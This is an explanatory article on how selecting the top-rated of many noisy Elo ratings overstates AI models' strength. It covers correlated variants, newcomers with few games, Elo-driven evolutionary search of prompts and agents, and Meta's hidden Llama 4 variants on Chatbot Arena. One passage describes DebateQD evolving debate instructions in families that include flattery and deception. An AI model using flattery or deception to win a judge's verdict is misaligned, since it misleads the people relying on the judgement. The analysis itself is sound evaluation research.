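The winner is strongest, on average, with about 16 candidates and 125 games each. At that point the noise is 31 points, close to the spread of true strength. With more candidates, the harm from the extra noise outweighs the benefit of the wider choice, and the winner from a field of 100 is weaker than the winner from a field of five.

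The best number of candidates rises with the total number of games, but less than proportionally. With 20,000 games, the best number is about 70, each playing 285 games, and the winner's real lead is 59 points. If the candidates play each other instead of outside opponents, every game counts towards two ratings, so about half as many games are needed.

Near the best number of candidates, adding or removing a few hardly affects the winner's strength. With 2,000 games, any number from 10 to 25 gives a real lead of 36 or 37 points, but the overstatement rises from 24 points with 10 candidates to 60 with 25. A developer who also wants an accurate rating for the winner therefore does better with 10 candidates, which gives up only about one point of strength.

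The top rating is a poor guide to this choice because it keeps rising as candidates are added. If a developer split the same 2,000 games among 100 candidates instead of 20, the winner's measured lead over the average would grow from 86 points to 209, while its real lead would fall from 37 to 27.

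## Candidates that share their luck or have played too little

The formulas so far assume that all the ratings are equally noisy and that each candidate's luck is independent of the others'. But developers often test several variants of one model on the same prompts, so the variants tend to be lucky or unlucky together, which makes the overstatement smaller. Candidates also often differ in how many games they have played, and then the top rating tends to go to one of the least tested.

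### Variants that answer the same prompts

Suppose a developer has 100 prompts and an older model's answer to each. Every new variant answers the same prompts, and an AI judge picks the better of the new and old answers to each. If the prompts happen to suit the new models, or the older model happened to answer badly, all the variants win more games than they should.

The correlation ρ between two variants' rating errors measures how much luck they share. It is 0 if their luck is unrelated and 1 if it is identical. For variants that each win half their games, ρ is the share of prompts on which they get the same result minus the share on which they get different results. If they get the same result on 80% of prompts, ρ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

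If ρ is the same for every pair of variants, each variant's error has a common part and a part of its own:

error of variant i = √ρ · σ · Z + √(1−ρ) · σ · ε_i

Here Z and all the ε_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The noise in each rating is still σ, but Z adds the same amount to every rating and so can't change their order. Picking the highest rating favours variants with a high ε_i, while Z still averages zero. For equally strong variants, the overstatement is therefore

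e_N · σ · √(1−ρ)

With eight equally strong variants and 100 games each, the top rating is too high by an average of 49 Elo points if the variants' luck is independent, 31 points if the correlation ρ between their rating errors is 0.6, and 16 points if ρ is 0.9.

Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, proved this result for studies that measure thousands of genes and follow up the ones with the largest apparent effects. They also showed that when the true values differ, the overstatement is the same as for independent candidates with a noise of σ√(1−ρ). The earlier formulas therefore still work with that smaller noise. For 20 candidates with a noise of 40 points and a spread of true strength of 30 points, they give:

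| Correlation ρ | Noise that affects the order | Overstatement | Lost strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 36 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the same prompts for every variant thus also helps the developer pick the best one.

The winner's lead over an outside rival, such as another company's model, is overstated in the same way, but the shared luck also affects that lead. Prompts that suit the whole family of variants make every variant's lead too large, and other prompts might make every lead too small. These errors from shared luck average out over many sets of prompts, but the developer usually has only one set.

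Candidates that are too weak to win don't add to the overstatement. Tan and colleagues proved that when candidates fall into two groups far apart in strength, the overstatement depends only on the stronger group. If 10 of the 20 candidates have no real chance of winning, N is effectively 10.

Rating errors can also be negatively correlated, because when two candidates play each other, a lucky win for one is an unlucky loss for the other. If two equally strong candidates play only each other, their rating errors are exactly opposite. The overstatement is then √2 times what it would be for independent ratings with the same noise.

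### Clones in shared and separate games

Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of a model, and all of them give the same answers to the same prompts and get the same verdicts. All 27 finish with the same rating, so picking the highest adds no overstatement. That rating may still be too high or too low, but entering more copies doesn't change it. In practice, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies give different answers to the same prompt and ρ is below 1.

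Similar candidates share their luck only if they also share their games. On Chatbot Arena, the copies would play separate games, with different visitors, questions and opponents, so their luck would be nearly independent even though the models are identical. The overstatement would be close to the full e_N · σ, or about 13 points with 27 copies and 3,000 even games each. It shrinks with more games, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, notes that for identical variants it eventually disappears.

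### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tested or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied companies that privately test k variants and submit the highest-scoring one. They asked how large k could be before the published lead over a particular rival stops being good evidence that the company has a better model.

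In their model, the scores of variant v and of the rival are

S_v = μ_v + √ρ_b · Z + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) · F + √(1 − ρ_w) · ε_v

S_rival = μ_rival + √ρ_b · Z + √(1 − ρ_b) · ε_rival

The μ terms are true values, and Z, F and the ε terms are independent standard normal draws. Z is luck that affects every model, such as the difficulty of the questions, and it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. F is luck that only the company's variants share, and ε_v is each variant's own luck. The correlation is ρ_w between two variants and ρ_b between a variant and the rival.

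Yang and Chen test the hypothesis that none of the k variants is truly better than the rival. Under that hypothesis, a large lead is most likely if every variant is exactly as good as the rival. In that case, the chance that the best variant leads by more than m is the average, over all values of G, of

1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w))^k

where G is the luck common to all k leads. It consists of F's contribution and the rival's own luck, and has a variance of 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. For a given G, the leads are independent, so the k-th power is the chance that all of them stay below m. The answer to Yang and Chen's question is the largest k for which the averaged chance is at most 5%. Because nobody outside the company knows ρ_w, they plot that number as a curve against the assumed correlation.

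The example uses 27 variants because Meta privately tested that many before releasing Llama 4. To pass the test, a lead has to exceed 1.645 standard errors if there are no hidden variants, and about 2.90 if there are 27 independent tries. The table covers cases in between when ρ_b is 0.5. The last column is calculated from √(1−ρ_w) · e_27.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Independent tries that need the same lead | Independent tries with the same average overstatement |
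|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 10 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 7 |
| 0.707 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 4 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 3 |

By Yang and Chen's measure, 27 correlated variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The numbers in the last column are lower because shared luck makes the winner's lead more variable without raising its average. A test that may be wrong only 5% of the time has to allow for the occasions when the whole family is lucky.

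When some pairs of variants are more alike than others, Yang and Chen use the lowest correlation of any pair. An average could mislead, because a family of near-copies with one very different variant has a high average correlation, but that variant still gives the company another chance at a lucky score.

### Which correlation counts

The same variants can be highly correlated on one score and weakly correlated on another. Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and gave them two standard tests. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K has 1,319 school-level maths problems. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90.

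However, the leaderboard they were studying ranks models by the plain average of their accuracies on each test. Accuracy is noisier on a smaller test, so GSM8K caused about 91% of the noise in the average despite having only 9% of the questions. The variants' correlation was 0.94 on MMLU, 0.40 on GSM8K, and 0.46 on the average of the two. Since √(1 − 0.46) is 2.3 times √(1 − 0.90), using the pooled correlation of 0.90 would underestimate the luck available to selection by more than half.

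The correlation of 0.46 also assumes that a repeated test would have new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen let the mix of MMLU subjects vary too, the correlation rose to 0.92, because the variants tended to do well in the same subjects. Both figures are valid, but a developer who cares only about the subjects on the test should use 0.46.

How much variants share their luck also depends on how the company makes them. Yang and Chen trained six families of 5 to 20 variants each. In the five families trained on example answers, the typical correlation on the averaged score was between 0.42 and 0.58. In the sixth, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, it was 0.81, because this training changed the model very little.

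### Testing published leads

Yang and Chen then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average accuracy on six tests. For 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers, they asked whether the higher-ranked model's lead was good evidence that its provider had the better model. Even assuming no hidden variants, only three leads were large enough. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the size needed. For the other 391 pairs, ordinary noise alone could explain the order, so the number of hidden variants made no difference.

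For the three remaining leads, the assumptions mattered:

- The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. If the correlation between variants was at least 0.56, it could withstand up to 17 hidden variants. To withstand 27, it needed a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the lead's estimated standard error and in the estimated correlation with the rival.
- The second model's lead was 3.26 standard errors. The model and its rival were so similar that the method could not be used with a correlation of 0.56. A cruder correction, which divides the 5% by 27 and works for any correlation, still supported the lead.
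- The third model's lead was 1.81 standard errors, and three hidden variants were enough to undermine it.

On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed the test for 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56, even after the same allowances. A lead that fails the test may still be real, because failing means only that luck could explain it.

Yang and Chen also fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to 135,632 public games between 52 models on Chatbot Arena. Among five pairs of models from the same company, the correlations were between −0.05 and −0.02, largely because the models played separate games. With correlations this close to zero, private variants there inflate the top rating by almost the full e_N · σ. Most neighbouring models at the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors apart. The top model led by 2.47 standard errors, which would be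 significant for a single model but not for the best of 27. One other lead, of 3.9 standard errors, remained significant after every correction.

The method doesn't estimate how many variants a company tested. All its correlations come from public models or from variants that Yang and Chen trained themselves, and a large AI company's private variants may be more or less alike. The method also assumes the company chose its variants before seeing any scores. If the company used early scores to design new variants, the guarantee no longer holds.

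### When some candidates have played far fewer games

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true strength of 1500. Ten have played 20 games each and ten have played 500 each, all against equally strong opponents of known rating. The noise in each rating is about 78 points in the first group and 16 in the second, so the highest rating averages about 1620 in the first group and 1524 in the second. About 99% of the time, the top-rated candidate overall is one that has played only 20 games.

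The top-rated candidate usually comes from the group with noisier ratings, even if that group is weaker. If the candidates with 500 games are each 50 points stronger than those with 20, a candidate with 20 games still has the highest rating in about five contests out of six. The developer then loses 50 points of strength by keeping it.

The least-tested candidates also tend to come last. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) describes the same pattern in maps of cancer rates, where places with little data have more than their share of both the highest and the lowest rates. According to Washington Monthly's *Why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013), schools with 50 pupils are more likely than schools with 500 to have very high or very low average scores, even if the pupils are equally able. The article adds that many charities, including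 the Gates Foundation, funded small schools after checking only which schools did best.

When some ratings are noisier than others, the top-rated candidate may not be the best choice. Suppose true strengths average 1500 with a standard deviation of 30 points. The formula for expected true strength then gives 1516 for a candidate rated 1620 after 20 games and 1547 for one rated 1560 after 500 games, so the second is the better choice despite its lower rating.

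### Undefeated newcomers

The extreme case is a newcomer that has won all its games, say five against opponents rated 1500. A candidate with a true strength of 1500 would win all five about 3% of the time, one at 1900 about 62% of the time, and one at 2300 about 95% of the time. The chance keeps rising with strength, so the Bradley-Terry estimate is infinite and the newcomer ranks first.

Average candidates can easily get such a record by luck. If 100 of them play five even games each, there is a 96% chance that at least one wins all five. If they play 20 games each, the chance that at least one wins all 20 is about one in 10,000.

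A whole group can have the same problem. If ten new models win every game against the older ones, all ten have infinite ratings relative to the older models, however often they beat each other. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives a 1957 condition that rules this out. However one divides the candidates into two groups, a candidate in each group must have beaten a candidate in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every candidate to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) confirms that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the ratings to be finite and unique once the zero point of the scale is fixed.

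Using a different win-probability curve doesn't necessarily help. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), the estimates also fail to exist in the Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution. Adjusting the win counts, as the paper does, keeps the ratings finite, and so does a prior that pulls them towards the average. A running Elo rating stays finite without either, because one game can never add more than K points. With K at 32, a newcomer that starts at 1500 and wins five games against opponents rated 1500 reaches only about 1573.

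### Minimum games and lower bounds

The simplest remedy is to leave candidates off the list until they have played enough games. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the current policy of the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, requires at least 1,000 votes before the site lists a model. If the games are evenly matched, this minimum limits the noise to about 11 points and makes an undefeated record practically impossible.

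Requiring a minimum number of votes limits the size of the error but doesn't remove the advantage of the less-tested candidates. Suppose 20 models are equally strong, and ten have 1,000 votes each while the other ten have 10,000 each. One of the models with 1,000 votes will have the top rating about 97% of the time. But the highest rating in that group is on average only about 17 points too high, compared with 5 points in the other group.

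Another remedy is to rank candidates by a cautious estimate of their strength instead of by the rating itself. The lower confidence bound is

lower bound = R − c · σ

where σ is the candidate's own rating noise. With c at 1.645, the bound is below the true strength about 95% of the time for a candidate chosen in advance. A rating of 1620 after 20 games has a lower bound of roughly 1480, and a rating of 1560 after 500 games has one of about 1534, so the better-tested candidate moves ahead.

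This formula doesn't work for an undefeated candidate, whose rating and noise are both infinite. The bound can instead be the strength that would give the candidate a 5% chance of winning every game. Against opponents rated 1500, that is about 1534 after five straight wins and 1683 after ten.

In the example with 20 equally strong candidates, ranking by this lower bound reduces the chance that a candidate with 20 games comes first from 99% to about 40%. If the candidates with 500 games are 50 points stronger, that chance falls from about 83% to 10%.

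How well this works depends on the number of candidates. In a group of N equally strong and equally noisy candidates, the highest lower bound is on average (e_N − c) · σ above their true strength. Noisier groups still have an advantage if e_N is larger than c, and e_N grows with N, so c has to be larger when there are more candidates. With ten candidates per group, e_N is 1.54, close to c = 1.645, so the two groups have similar chances. With 100 per group, e_N is 2.51, and the highest lower bound is about 67 points too high in the group with 20 games but only 13 points too high in the group with 500.

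Ranking by lower bounds also holds back good newcomers. After 20 games, a new candidate with a true strength of 1600 and a typical record has a lower bound of about 1467, slightly below the 1474 of an average candidate that has played 500 games. The newcomer needs more games to overtake it, and after 500 its own lower bound would be about 1573. Arena's policy is to show new and leading models to visitors more often, which helps newcomers get those games.

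## Evolutionary search with Elo as the fitness score

Evolutionary search rates a group of candidates, keeps the top-rated ones, makes altered copies of them, and repeats the process with the copies. The score that determines which candidates are kept is called the fitness score. Several recent systems use an Elo rating as the fitness score because an AI judge can often pick the better of two answers when there is no objective way to score either one.

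One round of the loop is a generation, and it has five steps:

1. Start with a group of candidates, such as ten versions of a prompt.
2. Pair them off. Both candidates in a pair do the same task, and a judge or an automatic test picks the winner.
3. Update the ratings from the results.
4. Keep the candidates with the highest ratings and discard the rest.
5. Ask a language model to write new candidates by altering or combining the survivors, then return to step 2.

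After the last generation, the developer keeps the candidate with the highest rating. Luck affects which candidates become parents in every generation, and at the end it makes the winner's rating too high.

### How four systems rate and select

*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEEVO, which evolves prompts. Two prompts answer the same question, two AI debaters argue over which answer is better, and a language model decides. Another model then reads the debate and writes a new prompt from the best parts of both. New prompts start at an Elo rating of 1000. A fixed number of places in the next generation go to new prompts, and the rest go to the highest-rated prompts.

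Each prompt plays only one game per generation. With ten prompts, the five generations that Nair and colleagues ran contain 25 games. New prompts have not played when the system chooses among them, so their ratings are all 1000 and give no basis for deciding which to keep.

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) evolves agents, which here are programs that call a language model to solve problems. In each round, three agents try the same 20 randomly chosen problems. Each pair of agents counts as one game, and the agent with more correct answers wins. New agents start at a rating of 1500, and K is 32. Each later round includes the previous round's winner, a newly written agent, and one of the two highest-rated other agents, picked at random. A full run has about 21 rounds, or roughly 60 games. With some 20 agents and two per game, each agent plays about six games on average.

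*AutoSG* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write solvers, which are programs that search for the best settings of something expensive to test, such as an antenna design. The model writes one solver from a published method, then ten refined versions of it. All 11 start with an Elo rating of 1500 and play about six games each. In each game, a judge compares two solvers by reading their code, without running it. The loop runs only once, so there is no second generation.

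AutoSG's ratings move quickly because K is 192 in a solver's first game, so a first win over an equally rated opponent adds 96 points. If the judge picked at random between equally good solvers, the noise after six games would be roughly 120 points, and the highest of the 11 ratings would be nearly 200 points too high.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes a fourth system, DebateQD, which evolves instructions for winning debates. The system started with 35 instructions in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, it replaced the lower-rated half of each family with new variants.

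| System | A newcomer's first rating | Who continues | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEVO | 1000 | A quota of new prompts, then the highest-rated | Highest Elo |
| RoboPhD | 1500 | The round's winner, a new agent, and one of the two highest-rated others | Highest Elo |
| AutoSG | 1500 | Nobody, since there is one generation | Highest Elo |
| DebateQD | Fitted from its matches | The top half of each family | The 15 highest Elo ratings |

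### Test scores before and after

All four systems tested their winners on tasks that weren't used to select them. In the table, "before" for DEEVO means asking the questions without a special prompt, and for RoboPhD it means the simple starting agent.

| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEVO | Customer-service dialogues (ABCD) | 68.5% | 83.7% |
| DEEVO | Following directions (BBH-Navigate, F1 score) | 91.3 | 97.0 |
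| RoboPhD | Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 27.8% | 65.8% |
| RoboPhD | Database queries (BIRD) | 52.2% | 64.5% |
| RoboPhD | Questions on company filings (DocFinQA) | 17.7% | 50.4% |
| RoboPhD | Scheduling cloud computers (negative cost) | −96.5 | −90.7 |

The gains are smaller when the starting point is strong. An earlier paper by Borthwick and Ash (2026), also called *RoboPhD*, used the same kind of Elo selection with 150 questions a round. With Claude Opus 4.5 writing the queries, the evolved agent raised accuracy on BIRD's official test from 72.16% to 73.67%.

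For AutoSG, the fairest baseline is the solver from the published method. On 15 large test functions, the judge's winner did significantly better than this baseline on nine, worse on four and about the same on two. Gu and colleagues also ran all the candidates afterwards and report that the judge reliably picked a top performer, though they ranked the solvers using only five runs each.

In DebateQD, Reedi and colleagues measured how often debates on new questions led a judge to the right answer. Instructions selected for persuasion did about as well on these questions as on the old ones, while those selected for correct answers usually did worse.

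These results show that the searches made real progress, but we can't use them to measure how overrated the winners were, because percentages of correct answers and Elo ratings are on different scales. Measuring the overrating would require new games rated on the same Elo scale.

### How much one generation gains

Offspring inherit a parent's text or code, but they are rated on different questions. A prompt that won because the questions happened to suit it doesn't pass on that advantage. On average, offspring therefore inherit only the part of the parent's lead that wasn't due to luck.

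Suppose first that changes to a parent are as likely to help as to harm. The average offspring is then exactly as strong as its parent, so each generation gains

true gain = reliability × the parent's rated lead over its generation's average

Animal breeders use the same rule, which they call the breeder's equation, with heritability in the place of reliability.

In the earlier example of 20 candidates, true strength has a spread of 30 points and rating noise has a spread of 40. The reliability is therefore 0.36, and the winner's rated lead averages 93 points. If all the offspring come from that winner, the next generation is on average 34 points stronger than the current one, and the other 60 points of the lead disappear.

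If each generation plays new games and its true strengths keep the same spread, the true gains accumulate while the overstatement stays at about 60 points. After ten generations, the winner's true strength is about 336 points above the original average, and its rating is about 396 points above it. Adding up the ten rated leads would give a gain of 934 points, nearly three times the real one.

Keeping more parents lowers the gain. If the top five of the 20 become parents, their average rated lead is 61 points and the true gain is 22. With ten parents, the lead is 38 and the gain is 14. The search improves more slowly, but the offspring are more varied.

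Progress also slows as the candidates become more alike. If the spread of true strength falls from 30 points to 10, reliability falls from 0.36 to 0.06 and the true gain falls from 34 points to less than 5. The winner's rated lead falls only from 93 points to 77, so a developer watching the leads would hardly notice that the search had stalled.

Something similar may explain why repeating the loop did not help AutoSG. Gu and colleagues refined the winner and judged the new versions again, once in one experiment and nine times in another. Neither experiment produced a significant overall improvement. The new versions may have differed too little for the judge to tell them apart, or the language model may have been unable to produce better ones.

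A wide spread of strength among candidates makes ratings look more accurate. In one DebateQD experiment, the correlation between Elo rating and test accuracy was 0.89, but one of the seven families consisted of deliberately bad instructions, such as to use incoherent arguments, and the search kept the worst of them. Bad instructions are easy to tell from good ones, so the correlation among the serious candidates could be much lower.

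Nair and colleagues report correlations of only 0.14 and 0.16 between DEEVO's Elo ratings and the correctness of individual answers. These figures understate how good the ratings are, because whether an answer is right depends heavily on the question. The two systems' correlations are therefore not comparable.

### When changes do harm

Changes to a good prompt or program often make it worse. If the average change costs d points, the formula becomes

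true gain = reliability × rated lead − d

The accuracy of selection can then determine whether the population improves or declines. With perfect ratings, the best of the 20 candidates is 56 points stronger than the average candidate, so a search whose changes lower strength by 40 points on average still gains 16 points per generation. With rating noise of 40 points, the top-rated candidate is really only 34 points stronger than average, and the population loses about 6 points per generation.

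The usual protection against a bad batch of offspring is to let the parent compete with them, so that it survives if they are all worse. But the parent was selected partly by luck, and if it keeps its old rating, that rating still includes the luck.

### Parents that keep a lucky rating

The simplest case, called a (1+1) evolution strategy, has one parent and one offspring at a time, and the offspring replaces the parent only if it has the higher rating. Suppose the parent is the winner from the example, with a rating of 1593 and a true strength of 1534. Each offspring's true strength varies around 1534 with a standard deviation of 30 points, and its rating has a further 40 points of noise.

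The offspring's ratings then have a standard deviation of 50 points around 1534, so only about 12% exceed 1593. Even an offspring that is really 30 points better than its parent has just a 23% chance of replacing it. If the parent had to play again for a new rating, that chance would be 70%.

The average gain per offspring shows what the old rating costs. Let x be the number of points by which the parent is overrated. An offspring's expected improvement is the reliability times its rating's lead over the parent's true strength, and it counts only when that lead exceeds x. Averaging over the bell curve gives

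gain per offspring = τ² / √(τ² + σ²) · φ(x / √(τ² + σ²))

For a parent overrated by 60 points, this is 3.5 points. If the parent gets a new rating each time, x averages zero but the noise of two ratings affects the comparison, so the gain is

τ² / √(τ² + 2σ²) · φ(0)

or 5.6 points. Re-testing makes each comparison more productive, but it also doubles the number of games. For the same number of games as before, the gain is only 2.8 points.

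So re-testing the parent every time isn't always worth it. An inflated parent rating keeps out good offspring, but it also keeps out bad ones that were rated too highly by chance. In this example, re-testing every time is worth it only if the parent is overrated by more than about 69 points.

An extremely lucky parent can stall the search. If it is overrated by 100 points, only one offspring in 44 replaces it, and the gain falls to about 1 point per offspring. If it is overrated by 150 points, only one in 740 replaces it. The developer can't see how lucky the parent was, but a long run of failed offspring is a warning sign. Re-testing the parent at that point takes little effort and can get the search moving again.

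### How existing systems re-test parents

Borthwick and colleagues tried a version of RoboPhD called King of the Hill, in which the current champion and one challenger solve the same 20 new problems each round. The champion's old results don't count, so it gets no benefit from past luck, although it keeps its place in a tie. This version did about as well as the standard one, scoring higher on two of the four tests and lower on the other two.

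In standard RoboPhD, agents keep their ratings, but the winner of a round always plays in the next round and highly rated losers often return. At K = 32, removing half of the excess rating an agent gained by luck takes about 15 games, or seven to eight rounds, which is more than a third of a run.

DEEVO's surviving prompts play one more game per generation, so the effect of luck on their ratings fades more slowly at the same K. In DebateQD, all surviving parents play in a new tournament alongside their offspring, which gives an overrated parent several chances to lose.

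Autoresearch, an earlier program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, works differently. In the version that Borthwick and colleagues adapted, an AI agent edits a program and keeps an edit if the score improves on a fixed set of validation problems. Running the parent again on those problems would remove luck in its answers, but the developer needs new problems to remove luck in the choice of problems.

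### Why a rising average may mean nothing

Ratings in an evolving pool can also drift for a reason unrelated to the winner's curse. Elo games only show how candidates compare with each other, so their results need not change if the whole pool improves equally. The average rating can also rise when no candidate has improved.

Suppose ten identical prompts start at 1000, and each plays one game with K at 32. The five winners move to 1016 and the five losers to 984. The system drops the losers and adds five new prompts at 1000, all identical to the old ones. The average rating is now 1008, and after another generation it is about 1012. Replacing low ratings with average ones raises the mean regardless of how good the prompts are.

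Nair and colleagues present the rise in DEEVO's average Elo over five generations as a sign that the prompts improved. The prompts may well have improved, since the test scores did too, but the average would probably have risen even if they hadn't. The highest rating is no better as evidence, because even in a pool of identical prompts, one would win the first game and gain rating points.

RoboPhD has the opposite problem, because its average rating cannot rise even when its agents improve, as they did on the grid puzzles, where accuracy more than doubled. It keeps a rating for every agent it has made, and each new agent starts at 1500. Games only move points from one agent to another, so the average stays at 1500 for the whole run, except that agents that merely copy another's behaviour lose 200 points.

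In DebateQD, the family of deliberately bad instructions makes the ratings harder to interpret, because as those instructions get worse, the gap between them and every other family widens even if the others don't improve. Reedi and colleagues also describe one family's rise to over 750 Elo as a 69% improvement in performance, but a percentage change in Elo has no meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

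To measure progress between generations, a developer needs a fixed opponent that every generation plays against, such as the original prompt or an older model. This prevents the rating scale from drifting, but luck still inflates the winner's rating.

### How often RoboPhD's ratings find the best agent

Borthwick and colleagues used a simulation to check how much RoboPhD's selection depends on luck. Three agents had true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%. Each attempted 600 problems, split into rounds of different sizes, and the Elo K-factor was 32. They repeated every setting 50,000 times for the Elo results. Picking an agent at random would find the best one 33.3% of the time.

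| Problems per round | Rounds | Best agent wins a round outright | Best agent has the highest Elo at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 26.7% | 43.7% |
| 20 | 30 | 30.5% | 47.0% |
| 30 | 20 | 32.7% | 49.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 36.4% | 52.2% |

With RoboPhD's actual round size of 20 problems, the best agent finishes with the highest rating 47.0% of the time. That is better than chance, but a weaker agent still gets the highest rating more than half the time.

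The 26.7% for single rounds of ten problems counts every tie as a failure, so it is misleading for Borthwick and colleagues to describe it as worse than random. A binomial calculation shows that their 45.0% for how often the best agent ranks first in rounds with 20 problems counts every tie for first place as a success. If a random draw settles the ties, as in RoboPhD, the best agent wins about 37% of these rounds, which is about 4 percentage points above chance rather than 12.

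Larger rounds do better because they turn the same difference in accuracy into a larger Elo gap. An agent with 70% accuracy is about 13 Elo points stronger than one with 69% if a game has 10 problems, 19 points stronger with 20 problems, and 33 points stronger with 60, while the noise of a running rating at K = 32 stays at around 50 points. The gap is smaller than the noise in all three cases, but it gets closer to the noise as rounds get larger.

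Elo also discards information here, because a win by one problem counts as much as a win by ten. If the developer added up each agent's correct answers over all 600 problems, the best agent would come first about 56% of the time. This method wouldn't work as well in a real run, where agents join at different times and face different problems. According to Borthwick and Ash, accuracy commonly swings between 60% and 80% from one sample of database questions to another. Comparing agents only within a round removes the effect of these swings, because the agents all face the same questions.

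A real run is also harder on newcomers than the simulation, in which all three agents play every round. An agent that joins in the last round plays only two games and can gain at most 64 points. If any other agent has a rating above 1564, the newcomer can't finish first, however good it is.

### Why noisy selection can still work

Borthwick and colleagues deliberately accept the noise. They argue that a search needs to produce good agents, and that selection only has to favour the better ones slightly for the advantage to build up over many generations. Testing each agent thoroughly would leave fewer rounds for creating new ones.

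The formula for the gain per generation supports this argument, up to a point. Suppose a developer can play 16,000 games against opponents of known rating and tests 20 candidates per generation. The spread of the candidates' true strength stays at 30 points, and the winner of each generation becomes the only parent of the next.

| Games per candidate | Generations | Total gain if changes are neutral | Total gain if changes cost 25 points | Overstatement of the final winner |
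|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 97 | 47 | 16 |
| 100 | 8 | 293 | 93 | 49 |
| 25 | 32 | 711 | −89 | 119 |

If changes are neutral on average, short tests are far better than long ones. Cutting the games per candidate to a quarter lowers the gain per generation by less than half and allows four times as many generations. The final winner is much stronger as a result, although it is also more overrated.

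If the average change lowers a candidate's rating by 25 points, however, 25 games per candidate are too few. Only 22 points of the winner's lead are real, so each generation is weaker than the last. The middle option is then best. The acceptable amount of noise in selection therefore depends on how good the language model is at writing improvements, which a developer can check by comparing offspring with their parents on fresh tasks.

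Some experimental evidence supports short tests. Borthwick and colleagues ran Autoresearch and GEPA, another system for evolving prompts and programs, with validation sets of 200 problems and then of 100. All the systems had a total budget of 1,500 evaluations, so GEPA could fully test about 7 candidates with the larger set and about 13 with the smaller one. The smaller set gave better test scores in all eight comparisons. Some differences were small, and luck could easily explain GEPA's gain of one percentage point in accuracy on the 400 grid puzzles, but eight out of eight would happen by luck only once in 256 times.

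The evidence for Elo selection itself is weaker. Standard RoboPhD beat both Autoresearch and GEPA on three of the four tests, but the systems differ in many other ways. King of the Hill, which has most of RoboPhD's features but not the three-way tournament, did nearly as well. Borthwick and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage over Autoresearch probably comes from those shared features.

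They also argue that noisy selection preserves diversity. If the top-rated agent always won, its descendants could soon fill the population, and the search might miss a better approach that needs several changes before it performs well. Luck sometimes lets a weaker agent survive long enough to contribute an idea. RoboPhD adds to the noise by breaking ties at random and drawing one of its three competitors partly at random.

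But a developer can preserve diversity without relying on rating errors. DEEVO reserves places for new prompts, and DebateQD selects within each family, so instructions that use flattery never compete with those that use logic. By a measure of difference in meaning, DebateQD's instructions were about 24% more varied than instructions that a model wrote from examples without selection.

Both arguments apply only before the final choice. A mistake in an early generation does little harm if later generations can correct it, and a weaker agent that survives may still have useful descendants, but the developer has to use the final winner as it is. Even if the search selects on 20 problems a round, the developer can reserve part of the budget to compare the last few candidates on fresh games.

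## Private testing of many model variants on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 one of Meta's new Llama 4 models entered Chatbot Arena in second place, but it was different from the model Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that the listed model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its games and added the downloadable version to the site.

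A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested at least 27 private variants on the site before the release. These are versions of a model that visitors meet under an invented name, and whose scores nobody has to publish. Most of the paper's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some companies test many variants on the site before a release.
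2. They release the variant with the highest score and keep the other scores hidden.
3. The highest of several scores is, on average, higher than a typical one.
4. The difference is large enough to change the ranking.
5. Only a few companies get to do this, so the ranking favours them.

The site's operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, dispute mainly the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism.

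### Counting the hidden variants

Private variants had names like "kronus" and "deep-inertia" that did not show who had made them, so the researchers asked the models. Between January and March 2025, their program started about 150 games a day on the site, 5,864 in all, and asked both models in each game who they were and who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes from games in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the ratings.

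The researchers traced 64 private models to ten providers and could not trace another 14. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, based on the maker named in each model's responses. In about 500 more games on the separate leaderboard for questions about images, they found 16 more from Meta, bringing the paper's total for Meta to 43. Those 16 competed for a different rating and gave Meta no extra chance of a lucky score on the main leaderboard, so the relevant count there is 27.

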